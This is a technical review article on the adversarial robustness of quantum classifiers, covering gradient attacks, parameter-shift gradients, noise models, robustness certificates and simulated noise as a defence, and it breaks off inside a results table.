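# Adversarial robustness of quantum classifiers: what simulations show and what quantum hardware shows

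## Quantum classifiers, adversarial examples and the levels of simulation

A quantum classifier is a program for a quantum computer that assigns an input, such as a small image, to one of several classes. Like an ordinary neural network, it can go wrong on an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier give the wrong class. Researchers have proposed many defences, but when they report that a quantum classifier withstands attack, they have usually shown it on an ordinary computer simulating a quantum one. A simulation contains only the imperfections that its programmer put in, whereas real quantum processors have many of their own. In *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues (2026) put typical qubit error rates between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand, against one in ten trillion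 or less for classical hardware.

### From an image to a predicted class

The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit. Its state combines two basic states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩, in the form a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the amplitudes a and b are complex numbers with |a|² + |b|² = 1. A measurement does not reveal the amplitudes. It returns 0 with probability |a|² or 1 with probability |b|², and the combination is gone. By convention the result 0 counts as +1 and the result 1 as −1. One run of a circuit followed by one measurement is a shot, and the average result over endlessly many shots is the output z, a number between −1 and 1. The probability of measuring 0 is then

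p = (z + 1) / 2

and a two-class classifier picks one class when p lies above 0.5 and the other when it lies below. An output of z = 0.1 means p = 0.55, a prediction that only just stands. With more classes the circuit has several outputs, and the class with the highest score wins.

To classify an image, a quantum circuit must first encode it in qubits. In angle encoding, each pixel's brightness sets the angle by which a gate rotates a qubit. The simplest version gives every pixel its own qubit, in the state cos(x)|0⟩ + sin(x)|1⟩, where x is the brightness rescaled to lie between 0 and π/2. An image of 16 × 16 pixels would need 256 qubits. Amplitude encoding needs far fewer because n qubits together have 2ⁿ amplitudes, so eight qubits can hold all 256 pixels. However, the circuit that prepares such a state grows exponentially longer with the number of qubits, which is a serious difficulty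 for present devices according to *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (West, Tsang and colleagues, 2023). A simulator doesn't need this circuit because it can write the amplitudes directly into memory.

Data re-uploading feeds the input into a circuit repeatedly, between trainable gates. Pérez-Salinas, Cervera-Lierta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Data re-uploading for a universal quantum classifier* that this lets even a single qubit serve as a general classifier. Wendlinger and Tscharke (2024) simulate such a classifier in *Adversarial attacks and robustness for quantum machine learning*, a tutorial for the quantum software PennyLane. The classifier has eight qubits and 32 layers of gates, and it sorts 16 × 16 images into four symbols. Each of the 256 pixels enters three times, giving 768 rotation angles. Each angle is a trained weight times the pixel's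 value, plus a trained offset.

Those weights and offsets are the classifier's settings, θ. Training starts from random settings and scores the outputs on labelled examples with a loss. A common choice is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. This loss is near zero for a confident correct answer and grows without limit as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong one. An optimizer on an ordinary computer then adjusts the settings to lower the average loss. After four passes over 200 images, the tutorial's classifier got 98% of 50 held-out images right.

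### Finding adversarial examples

An attack turns this procedure around. The settings stay fixed, and the attacker looks for a change δ to the input x that raises the loss L for the correct class y, while no pixel moves by more than a small limit ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

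x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The term ∇ₓL is the input gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. FGSM ignores the size of each slope and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. These small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, they shift the model's internal sum by ε·m·n, so if an image has enough pixels, a barely visible change can shift the sum a great deal. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, a simple classical classifier of handwritten digits misread 99.9% of the altered images.

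Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out in that sum. Goodfellow and colleagues also compared random and adversarial changes in training. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training it on images with random noise left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while a network of the same type trained on FGSM images with their correct labels had an error of 17.9%. Much of the noise in a quantum processor is also random, so a quantum classifier's tolerance of that noise does not establish that it tolerates an attack.

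Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π pulls the image back into the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They argued from this that PGD is close to the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. Against the tutorial's simulated quantum classifier, ten PGD steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.1 cut accuracy on the training images from nearly 100% to about 10%.

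Both recipes, as they stand, are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the circuit and its settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers. A common workaround is the transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with full knowledge of how it works, and submits the resulting images to the real target.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under attack. It depends on the attack as much as on the classifier. A weak attack leaves it high, so any measured value is only an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy under the best possible attack. Adversarial training tries to raise robust accuracy. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the trainer chooses the parameters θ that minimize the average of the largest loss that any allowed perturbation δ can produce. In practice,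 the trainer runs an attack such as PGD in every round of training and fits the classifier to the resulting adversarial examples.

### What an input gradient costs

Everything above depends on the input gradient, which simulators and quantum processors have to obtain differently. Software for ordinary neural networks uses backpropagation, which runs the calculation once, stores the intermediate values and works backwards from them to compute the whole gradient. A simulator can also do this for a quantum circuit. *Evaluating analytic gradients on quantum hardware* (Schuld, Bergholm and colleagues, 2018) explains that a quantum processor can't, because measuring the intermediate quantum states would disturb the computation.

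What a processor can do is run the circuit again with one angle changed. For an ordinary rotation gate with angle φ, the slope of the output f is

∂f/∂φ = ½ [ f(φ + π/2) − f(φ − π/2) ]

This is the parameter-shift rule. It resembles estimating a slope from two nearby points, but the points are half a turn apart and the result is exact. It is exact because the output, as a function of one such angle, is a sine wave plus a constant, and for a sine wave these two values determine the slope at the midpoint. If the same number controls several gates, the experimenter shifts each gate separately and adds the results.

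In the tutorial's classifier, each pixel feeds three gates and each gate needs two shifted circuits, so one input gradient takes 2 × 3 × 256 = 1,536 circuits, plus the unshifted one. Ten steps of PGD on a single image take more than 15,000 circuits, and the processor has to run each one for many shots. Wierichs, Izaac and colleagues (2021) point out in *General parameter-shift rules for quantum gradients* that cloud providers typically bill and queue jobs per distinct circuit. The method in *Computing the gradients with respect to all parameters* (He, 2023) combines all the shifted versions into one circuit with two extra qubits, but each shot applies at most one shift, chosen at random, so the method needs more shots for the same precision. An experimenter with limited time on a device therefore has a strong reason to compute the attack on a simulator, even when the device makes the predictions.

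### Five levels of test

Several kinds of test fall between an ideal circuit and a physical one, and they differ in which of the following errors they include. Readout bias means that the device misreads 1 as 0 more often than 0 as 1, or the reverse. Crosstalk is the disturbance that an operation on one qubit causes in another. Correlated errors affect several qubits together, whether through crosstalk or an outside event such as a cosmic ray. Leakage occurs when a qubit leaves the states |0⟩ and |1⟩ altogether. Drift is change over time in the processor's error rates and control settings.

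| Level of test | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation | The ideal circuit, with outputs to numerical precision | Shot noise and all hardware errors |
| Simulation with finite shots | The scatter that comes from a limited number of measurements | All hardware errors |
| Textbook noise channel | One idealized error, usually depolarizing noise, at a strength the researcher chooses | Differences between qubits, readout bias, correlated errors, crosstalk, leakage, drift |
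| Device noise model | Gate errors, relaxation and readout errors from one calibration of a real processor | Correlated errors, crosstalk, leakage, drift since the calibration |
| The processor itself | Every error present during the run | Other devices and other days |

Finite shots matter most when the classifier's output z is near the decision boundary at z = 0. The standard error of an estimated z is √((1 − z²)/N) for N shots. With z = 0.1 and 100 shots, it is about 0.1, as large as the output itself, and the classifier gives the wrong answer roughly one time in six even if the circuit itself is error-free. With 10,000 shots, the standard error falls to 0.01 and the risk of a wrong answer becomes negligible. Simulators reproduce this scatter well. *Hardware-Efficient Error Mitigation and Shot-Efficient Sampling on IBM Quantum Hardware* (2026) reports a variance of 5.71 × 10⁻⁶ over 20,000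 simulated shots, against a theoretical 5.21 × 10⁻⁶.

Depolarizing noise replaces the state ρ of n qubits, with some strength λ, by a completely random state:

ρ → (1 − λ)ρ + λ I/2ⁿ

where I/2ⁿ stands for the random state. Applied to the whole register just before measurement, it multiplies z by 1 − λ and does nothing else. At λ = 0.5, an output of z = 0.6 becomes 0.3 and p drops from 0.8 to 0.65. The classifier grows less sure, but no input changes class as long as there are enough shots to see the difference. This is an unusually gentle kind of error, and a convenient one for theory. (Some authors write the channel with a strength β for random flips of a single qubit, in which case λ = 4β/3, so quoted noise strengths are not always comparable.)

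A device noise model can push an input into the other class, which depolarizing noise before the measurement cannot do. *Data-Efficient Quantum Noise Modeling via Machine Learning* (Ji, Roth and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version for IBM's processors. After each ideal gate, the simulator applies depolarizing noise and then thermal relaxation, the gradual decay of |1⟩ towards |0⟩ and the loss of the phase relation between the two. The software sets the strength of the depolarizing noise, which is not measured separately, so that the total error matches the gate's measured error rate. A table of misreading probabilities then distorts the final counts. Both relaxation and misreading can favour one outcome. Suppose a device misreads 0 as 1 in 1% of cases and 1 as 0 in 5%. If the true probability of 0 is p, the measured probability is 0.05 + 0.94p, so an input with a p of 0.48 comes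 out at 0.501, in the other class.

The standard model still assumes that each gate's errors are independent of the rest of the processor and have not changed since the last calibration. *Spectral Geometry and Bosonic-Bloch Probes* (2026), which compares such a model with hardware runs, treats it as a lower bound on the real noise because it neglects correlated errors, leakage and noise that depends on earlier operations. Some simulations claim to cover crosstalk, but the simplest method, according to the review *Crosstalk In Contemporary Quantum Devices* (2026), only raises the error rates of individual gates. The errors remain independent, so the method does not model crosstalk in the proper sense.

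Ji and colleagues fitted one such model, with 20 adjustable parameters, to earlier runs on IBM processors. Its predicted outputs were on average about 50% closer to the measured ones than the standard model's, and up to 65% closer, but they had to refit it for each combination of algorithm and device. *Towards a Digital Twin of Noisy Quantum Computers* (Mueller, Zanner and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of a five-qubit processor that includes constant crosstalk between neighbours and errors in preparing the starting state. Over many hours and eight test circuits on four of the qubits, the total variation distance between model and machine averaged 0.15. This distance is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of results. A gap of this size in a classifier's p could move a prediction of 0.6 across the boundary, although the test circuits were not classifiers.

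Results from the processor include every error, but the effects are mixed together. *Hardware-Efficient Error Mitigation and Shot-Efficient Sampling on IBM Quantum Hardware* describes a useful way to separate them by running the same circuits in exact simulation, in simulation with a device noise model from the same calibration, and on the hardware. Both the noisy simulation and the hardware run have shot noise, so a gap between them that is larger than the shot noise points to crosstalk, drift or correlated errors.

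### Four steps that can run on different machines

A claim of robustness depends on four steps: training the classifier, computing the attack, classifying the clean input, and classifying the attacked input. Each step can run on a different level, so "tested on quantum hardware" may mean that only one of them ran on hardware.

When a classifier is trained and attacked in exact simulation but makes its predictions on a quantum processor, the attack is in effect a transfer attack from the ideal circuit to its imperfect physical copy. If the attack succeeds, the physical classifier is vulnerable. A failure is harder to interpret, because the physical classifier may resist attacks, or its decision boundary may only be slightly different from the simulated one that the attack was designed for. The natural way to distinguish these explanations is to compute an attack from the processor's own outputs,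 but this requires more runs on the processor.

A simpler reason to make both predictions on the same machine is that the hardware itself can lower accuracy. Suppose a classifier scores 98% on clean images in simulation and 80% on attacked images on a processor. If it scores 82% on clean images on that processor, the attack lowered its score by only two points and the hardware accounts for the other 16. If it scores 97%, the attack lowered its score by 17 points.

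This line of work descends from *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Lu, Duan and Deng, 2020), which ran all four steps in simulation. They simulated their circuits on a classical cluster and computed the attack gradients to machine precision by automatic differentiation, the general form of backpropagation. They trained a classifier on amplitude-encoded handwritten digits, reduced to 16 × 16 pixels, to tell 1 from 9 with 98% accuracy. Five steps of an iterated form of FGSM reduced the accuracy to zero, though the attacked states still had an average fidelity above 0.73 with the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. Transfer attacks also worked, but less well. Images that fooled classical networks reduced the accuracy of a quantum classifier trained on four digits from 92% to between 52% and 68%.

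Lu and colleagues recognized that changing every amplitude independently would be difficult in a laboratory, because it would take complicated and very precise operations on all the qubits at once. They also simulated an attacker who can only rotate each qubit slightly on its own. That attack was weaker. After six steps the classifier still had about 14% accuracy, even though the average fidelity had already fallen to 0.2.

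Lu and colleagues defended the classifier with adversarial training, which raised accuracy above 98% on both clean and attacked images. However, they tested it against the same kind of attack used in training, and warned that it does less well against a different kind. West and colleagues repeat the warning in their review. The 2020 study also includes one test with depolarizing noise, applied to the input states without an attack. Accuracy fell roughly in line with fidelity and far more slowly than under attack, which supports the claim that adversarial changes differ from random noise. The test does not show how an attack fares against a noisy circuit.

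Lu and colleagues ended their paper by calling an experimental demonstration a crucial step towards practical use. Three years later, West and colleagues made the point more strongly, writing that although simulations had predicted a severe vulnerability, its true test had to take place on real quantum hardware, with its noise and constraints. By then, one group had reported such an experiment on superconducting qubits.

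## Theoretical guarantees and what they assume about the device

A theorem can cover every attack on a classifier, including those not tested in experiments, as long as its premises hold. Since 2019, theorists have proved some results showing that a quantum classifier must have misclassified states close to its inputs, and others guaranteeing that there are none within a certain distance.

### How near the closest misclassified state is

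The pessimistic results came first. Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, considered inputs drawn uniformly at random from all possible states of n qubits, a space of dimension d = 2ⁿ. Suppose the classifier gets a share μ of these inputs wrong without any attack, and its owner will accept at most a share R of inputs that have a misclassified state within distance ε. Then the attacker's changes must satisfy

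ε² < (4/d) · ln( 2 / (μ(1 − R)) )

where ε is the Hilbert–Schmidt distance, a measure of the difference between the operations that prepare the two states. Each added qubit doubles d and halves the bound on ε², so ten more qubits shrink it about a thousandfold.

The reason is that in a space of very many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that takes up a fixed share of the whole, an effect called concentration of measure. The misclassified states form such a region, so almost every correctly classified state has one of them nearby. The argument uses no property of the circuit, and better hardware would not remove the vulnerability. Liu and Wittek also found that the number of copies needed to check a state for tampering this small grows exponentially with the number of qubits, which could cancel the speed advantage that motivated the quantum classifier.

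Any trained classifier makes some errors, so it meets the premise that μ is above zero. The premise about random inputs is weaker, because amplitude-encoded photographs occupy a tiny part of the state space. Their amplitudes are all real and non-negative, and neighbouring ones tend to be similar. The theorem also establishes only that a misclassified state exists nearby, and an attacker who can change pixels, but not the quantum state directly, may be unable to reach it.

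In *Robust in Practice*, Liao, Convy and colleagues (2020) replaced the random states with states that a smooth function generates from normally distributed random numbers, much as image generators produce pictures. For these states, robustness still falls as qubits are added, but polynomially rather than exponentially. Whether a given set of images behaves this way depends on the data, not on the processor.

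Dowling, West and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers* that the dependence of robustness on the number of qubits can disappear. The outputs of a large random circuit cluster around z = 0, where a tiny change can flip the class, but training pushes the outputs away from zero for inputs that resemble the training data. The argument assumes that there are enough training examples for the number of trainable gates and that test inputs come from the same source as the training set. It also uses an average over inputs, so individual images can still lie close to the boundary.

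### A certificate from two measured probabilities

A robustness certificate deals with one input at a time, so it needs no assumption about how inputs are distributed. The most useful one for hardware comes from Guan, Fang and Ying (2020), in *Robustness Verification of Quantum Classifiers*. Let p₁ be the probability of the predicted class and p₂ that of the runner-up. No change of the input state can alter the prediction as long as the infidelity, which is 1 minus the fidelity between the original and the changed state, stays below

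R = ½ (√p₁ − √p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is 0.2, so every state whose fidelity with the original input is above 0.8 gets the same class. R rises to 0.4 at p₁ = 0.99 and falls to 0.01 at p₁ = 0.6.

The guarantee follows from two facts. The first is that no physical process can make two states easier to tell apart, so the two sets of outcome probabilities are at least as similar in fidelity as the two input states, regardless of the circuit, its noise and its measurement. The second is that the predicted class changes only if the class that was most probable loses its lead. If the original probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the most similar outcome without a lead is 0.5 and 0.5, which has a fidelity of exactly 0.8 with the original. An input that flips the class must therefore have a fidelity of 0.8 or less with the original input.

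Because the first fact holds for any physical process, the certificate also holds on noisy devices. It covers mixed states (the partly random states that noise produces) and any measurement. It remains valid despite gate errors, crosstalk, leakage and readout bias, and the experimenter does not have to know how large they are. Guan and Ying (2026), in *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, stress that one can compute the bound from the measured outcomes alone, and a 20-qubit experiment has since used the bound. But if noise lowers p₁ from 0.9 to 0.7, the certificate drops from 0.2 to 0.04, whether or not adversarial examples are any closer.

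Weber, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing*, derived the same formula for two classes from quantum hypothesis testing, in which a tester receives one of two known states and must decide which it is. The tester limits the false-alarm rate and looks for the measurement that misses the alternative least often. A classifier that assigns the clean state to its class with probability 0.9 is such a test, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1. If even the best test at that rate misses the changed state more than half the time, the classifier must also assign the changed state to the original class more than half the time, so its prediction stays the same.

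Weber and colleagues give the example of a single qubit in the state |0⟩, classified with probability 0.9. The certificate covers rotations of up to 0.93 radians. At a rotation of π/3, or 1.05 radians, the best test misses the rotated state only 44% of the time, so the guarantee no longer applies, and they give a classifier that misclassifies that state. They also prove that for any state outside the certified range, some classifier with the same probability on the clean input gives the wrong answer, so nobody can derive a larger certificate from that probability alone. A particular classifier may still be more robust than its certificate.

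Classical classifiers usually give a definite output, so the comparable classical method has to add random noise to obtain probabilities. A quantum classifier gets them from measurement, as West and colleagues also note.

### What the certificate does not cover

The proof assumes that the same process acts on the clean and attacked inputs, which is no longer true if the processor drifts between the two. If an experimenter issues a certificate in the morning with p₁ = 0.9 and the error rates change by the afternoon, the certificate no longer describes the device. Errors in the encoding step cause a similar problem. Different images need different gate settings, which can produce different errors, so the certified distance applies to the states the device actually prepared, not the ideal ones.

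Weber and colleagues estimate p₁ by running the circuit N times, taking the observed share of the winning class, and subtracting a safety margin of √(ln(1/α)/2N), where α is the accepted risk that the certificate is wrong. If the observed share is 0.9 and α is 5%, the certificate is 0.08 with 100 shots, 0.15 with 1,000, and 0.18 with 10,000, compared with 0.2 if p₁ were known exactly. The 5% risk applies to each image separately, so a few certificates in a large test set may be invalid. The procedure also treats the shots as independent repetitions under constant conditions, so it again assumes no drift.

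R limits the distance between quantum states, but an attacker on an image classifier changes pixels, and the encoding determines how far a given pixel change moves the state. With angle encoding, one qubit per pixel and a 16 × 16 image, shifting every angle by δ lowers the fidelity to cos⁵¹²(δ), which reaches 0.8 at δ ≈ 0.03. A certificate of 0.2 therefore covers a change of about 2% of the full brightness range in every pixel at once, whereas attacks commonly allow 10%. With amplitude encoding, the same certificate covers any change whose length as a vector is below about 45% of the image's, regardless of the number of pixels. Dowling and colleagues show that, in general, a small change ε in each of N pixels moves the state by an amount proportional to √N · ε under angle encoding and to ε under amplitude encoding. An attack can still exceed the larger allowance of amplitude encoding. The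 one that Lu and colleagues simulated on amplitude-encoded digits lowered the average fidelity to just over 0.73, below the 0.8 that this certificate covers.

With data re-uploading, the certificate's limit on state changes can't be converted into a limit on pixel changes. The image enters only as gate angles, so no input state holds it, and the certificate can only limit how far the final state may move before measurement. How much the pixels may change then depends on the trained circuit and can't be calculated from the two measured probabilities.

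Weber and colleagues also apply the certificate to natural noise. If the type of noise is known, they can calculate how strong it must be before it could change a prediction. For a qubit in an equal combination of |0⟩ and |1⟩, classified with probability 0.9, their formula guarantees the same prediction under phase damping, the loss of the phase relation between the two states, up to a strength of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest using this calculation for a classifier that its makers develop on one device and users run on another. The calculation requires an accurate noise model of the second device.

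### Exact bounds and the VeriQR tool

Guan and colleagues showed that someone who knows the whole circuit, including its noise, can find the nearest misclassified state exactly instead of relying on a lower bound. The method minimizes the infidelity with the original state over all valid quantum states that give another class at least as much probability as the original class. Because quantum operations are linear, this is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem that standard software can solve and whose local minima are all global. In contrast, exact verification of ordinary neural networks, which are non-linear, is NP-complete.

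The worst-case running time still rises as the 6.5th power of the dimension, so each added qubit multiplies it by about 90. The problem becomes NP-hard if the attacker can produce only pure states, as when someone changes the pixels of an image and the encoding is ideal. Guan and Ying add that full knowledge of the circuit is rare on present devices, whose noise is partly unknown. A bound computed from a wrong noise model may not hold for the real device, even if the computation is exact.

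In *VeriQR*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2024) built these methods into a program. It reads a circuit, inserts noise of random strength at random points to imitate hardware, and checks each input with the quick bound, then uses the exact method on those the bound does not certify. For an eight-qubit classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 3s, the quick bound certified 93.8% of the inputs at an infidelity of 0.003 in 0.05 seconds. The exact method raised this to 96.0% in 18.5 seconds. This threshold is easy to meet because any input with a p₁ above about 0.555 passes.

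Added noise did not increase the number of certified inputs in any of their classifiers. The certified share fell slightly, to 95.7%, for the digits, and from 97.4% to 96.7% for an eight-qubit clothing classifier at the strongest noise they list. Noise did improve the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio between a change in the output probabilities and the change in the input that caused it. For example, depolarizing noise lowered it to 0.83 in one 20-qubit circuit, and Lin and colleagues conclude that noise can enhance "global robustness". Both findings are correct, because noise compresses all differences between outputs, including the lead of the correct class. A smaller response to an attack does not help a classifier if the lead that the attack has to overcome shrinks as well.

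### Whether depolarizing noise adds protection

The same compression decides how to read the best-known theorem in the field. Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*, derived a guarantee from depolarizing noise that grows as the noise gets stronger. They start from the effect of the noise on the probability p of a class. With K classes and noise of strength λ, it becomes

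q = λ/K + (1 − λ)p

The noise has the same effect wherever it occurs in the circuit, and several noisy steps combine into one. For example, twenty steps of strength 0.01 act like a single step of strength 0.18.

The next ingredient is differential privacy, a concept from data protection. An algorithm has this property if a small change of its input can change the probability of any output by no more than a fixed factor. Depolarizing noise provides it because it gives every class a minimum probability of λ/K. When two input states are a trace distance T apart, the factor is at most

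1 + D(1 − λ)T/λ

where D is the dimension of the measured system, which is 2 for a classifier that reads out one qubit. Trace distance is the largest difference that any measurement can find between the probabilities of an outcome for the two states. An attack can at worst divide the leader's probability by this factor and multiply the runner-up's by it, so the class stands if the leader starts ahead by more than the factor squared. For two classes and one measured qubit, this means

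T < λ / (2(1 − λ)) · ( √(q/(1 − q)) − 1 )

Weber and colleagues quote the guarantee in this form. Jin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) also quote it this way in *Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor*, and they applied it to a real device.

Noise pulls q towards one half. At λ = 0.5, no two-class classifier can have a q above 0.75. The permitted distance rises steeply with λ if q is held fixed, but a fair test should increase the noise on a single classifier and let q change with it.

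For comparison, a much simpler guarantee follows from the definition of trace distance, because an attack of size T can lower the leading probability by at most T. A noiseless classifier with p = 0.9 therefore keeps its prediction for every T below 0.4. Weber and colleagues prove this bound, and so do Dowling and colleagues, who write it as 0.8 because they measure distance without the factor of ½. Du and colleagues include the ½, so their numbers can be compared directly with those of Weber and colleagues. The table is for a classifier whose noiseless probability is 0.9.

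| Noise strength λ | Measured probability q | Distance guaranteed by the noise theorem | Distance guaranteed by the simple bound | Shots needed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 100 |

The noise theorem's bound approaches 0.4 but never exceeds it. For any starting probability p, the limit is p − ½. The simple bound stays at 0.4 because the noise shrinks the lead and the distance between the two states by the same factor. As the noise increases, more of the classifier's existing robustness can be proved this way.

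Du and colleagues' first lemma, that depolarizing noise never changes the predicted class, leads to the same conclusion without any arithmetic. The lemma applies to both attacked and clean states, so with unlimited shots the noisy and noiseless classifiers give the same answer for every input and have the same adversarial examples at the same distances. Noise may still hinder an attacker who has to measure gradients, but it does not move the adversarial examples further from the clean inputs.

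Their simulation fits this reading. For one test flower from a standard data set, the classifier's probability was 0.589 without noise and 0.545 with noise of strength 0.5. With that noise, the theorem guarantees robustness up to a distance of about 0.047, while the simple bound gives 0.089 without noise. An attack of size 0.02 failed and one of size 0.2 succeeded, which is consistent with both bounds. With only 50 shots, however, the noisy classifier also misclassified the flower under the weaker attack, because noise had made the gap between the class probabilities too small to detect reliably with so few measurements.

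Du and colleagues consider it an advantage that their formula contains no details of the circuit, whereas the corresponding classical guarantee depends on the network's sensitivity, which is often intractable to compute. The simple bound shares this advantage. The noise theorem also depends more on system size than it first appears to. D is 2ⁿ for classifiers that measure all n qubits, so with ten qubits the guaranteed distance is 512 times smaller than for a single measured qubit at the same q.

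The theorem assumes depolarizing noise across the whole register, which is doubtful on a processor. Real errors mostly affect one or two qubits at a time, and later gates spread them in ways that depend on the circuit. Relaxation and readout bias can even change the predicted class. Jin and colleagues report that bit-flip and phase-flip errors on their trapped-ion device made the results deviate from the depolarizing theory. Putting a measured q into the formula therefore does not give a valid certificate unless the noise has been shown to have the assumed form. The certificate of Guan and colleagues does not require noise of this form.

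### Added rotations, secret encodings and chaotic circuits

An experimenter can add noise deliberately instead of relying on the hardware's own noise. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness of Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Examples through Quantum Noise*, proved a certificate for classifiers with random rotations, again using differential privacy, and tested it in simulation with noise from a seven-qubit IBM device. The assumption about the noise is easier to meet here because software can draw the rotation angles from the distribution the proof requires. The processor's own errors add to the noise from the rotations, and here too the noise reduces the lead of the correct class. A fair comparison would be between this certificate and the one for the same classifier without added rotations.

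*Enhancing Quantum Adversarial Robustness by Randomized Encodings* (2022) describes a defense that relies on keeping the choice of encoder secret from the attacker. Alice prepares a quantum state and sends it to Bob to classify, and Eve may tamper with it on the way. Alice and Bob share a codebook of encoders and matching decoders, and Alice picks one pair at random for each state. They can agree on the choice by quantum key distribution, a method of sharing keys that reveals eavesdropping. Eve may know the classifier, but without knowing the encoder she can't tell which changes to the state would do damage. The paper gives analytical bounds on the resulting robustness for both present-day trainable circuits and future error-corrected machines.

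The codebook protects the state only between encoding and decoding. Someone who alters the photograph before Alice encodes it doesn't need to know the codebook, because Bob's decoder will restore the altered version. Most attacks on image classifiers alter the image at this earlier stage. The encoders and decoders also add gates, which introduce errors on present hardware.

Dowling and colleagues study whether the dynamics of the trained circuit can protect it from an attacker who makes large changes, but only to a few qubits. Such an attack can succeed only if the circuit carries information from those qubits to the ones it measures, a process called scrambling. An out-of-time-order correlator quantifies scrambling by measuring how much a disturbance at one place affects a later measurement at another. Under angle encoding, a circuit that scrambles little is safe from these local attacks.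 Under amplitude encoding, changing a few pixels changes the state only slightly, so the simple distance bound usually covers the attack.

The same paper also considers universal attacks, which use one fixed perturbation to try to fool the classifier on every image. A chaotic circuit should resist these attacks because the measured quantity, traced back to the input, becomes too complicated for any single perturbation to flip the classification of every image. This result rests on a conjecture, which the paper supports with numerical evidence and a proof under a stricter condition, and it does not extend to amplitude encoding.

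A circuit cannot have both of these protections. Under the definitions used for them, chaos is a stronger condition than scrambling, so a circuit chaotic enough to resist universal attacks also scrambles and loses the guarantee against local ones. Both properties are also hard to secure on hardware. Chaos requires deep circuits, which accumulate errors, and crosstalk can carry a disturbance between qubits that the programmed circuit keeps apart.

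### Which premises a processor meets

| Result | Main assumptions | Does a device meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wittek: misclassified states get closer as qubits are added | Uniformly random input states; some errors without attack; free choice of changes to the state | It makes errors, but encoded images are not random states |
| Liao and colleagues: robustness falls only polynomially | A smooth function generates the states from Gaussian numbers | Depends on the data rather than the device |
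| Guan and colleagues, Weber and colleagues: certificate from measured probabilities | The same process acts on clean and attacked states; enough shots | Approximately, while drift is small |
| Guan and colleagues: exact distance | Complete description of circuit and noise | Rarely |
| Du and colleagues: guarantee from depolarizing noise | Depolarizing noise of known strength on the whole register | No, at best approximately |
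| Huang and colleagues: certificate from random rotations | Rotations with a known distribution | Yes for the added rotations; hardware errors come on top |
| *Enhancing Quantum Adversarial Robustness by Randomized Encodings* | Secret choice of encoder; tampering only after encoding | Secrecy depends on the users; accurate encoding depends on the device |
| Dowling and colleagues: protection from local attacks | Little scrambling between attacked and measured qubits | Possible in shallow circuits with low crosstalk |
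| Dowling and colleagues: protection from universal attacks | A chaotic circuit, angle encoding and an unproved conjecture | Not established; the required depth adds errors |

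## Simulated noise as a defence

The theorem of Du and colleagues requires pure depolarizing noise, which a real processor rarely produces but a simulator can apply at any strength. Several groups have therefore used simulations to test whether noise protects a classifier from attack. Their results range from some protection to none, partly because they measured different things.

Simulating noise takes more computation, which limits what these studies could test. To include noise, a simulator usually has to replace the 2ⁿ amplitudes of n qubits with a density matrix, a table of 4ⁿ numbers that can also describe mixed states. Nine qubits then require 262,144 numbers instead of 512, and an attack repeats the calculation for every gradient. In *Adversarial Robustness in Fake Quantum Simulators*, Maußner and Reers (2026) project that their classifier would take about 11 times as long to run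 with eight qubits as with four.

### Attacks on the input

In *Quantum Neural Networks under Depolarization Noise*, Winderl, Franco and Lorenz (2023) tested the prediction of Du and colleagues on seven classification tasks. They trained amplitude-encoded classifiers without noise, added depolarizing noise of strength 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and then attacked them with FGSM on handwritten digits and PGD on a small data set of iris flowers. The digit classifiers had eight qubits. The simulator calculated all outputs exactly, so the results contain no shot noise.

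Noise raised accuracy under attack for the flowers and for two sets of medical records. However, it usually did so only for large perturbations, when the attack had already reduced accuracy to about 50% or lower, no better than guessing between two classes. Winderl and colleagues doubt that this is useful in practice. Noise brought no significant gain for a classifier that separates 1s from 9s, and none for classifiers that distinguish four or ten digits.

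Their results for photographs of aeroplanes and trucks show how noise can look like a defence. Here the attack changed each edge feature calculated from a photograph by up to 0.03.

| Noise strength | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5% | 56% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 58% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 49% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 49% | 100% |

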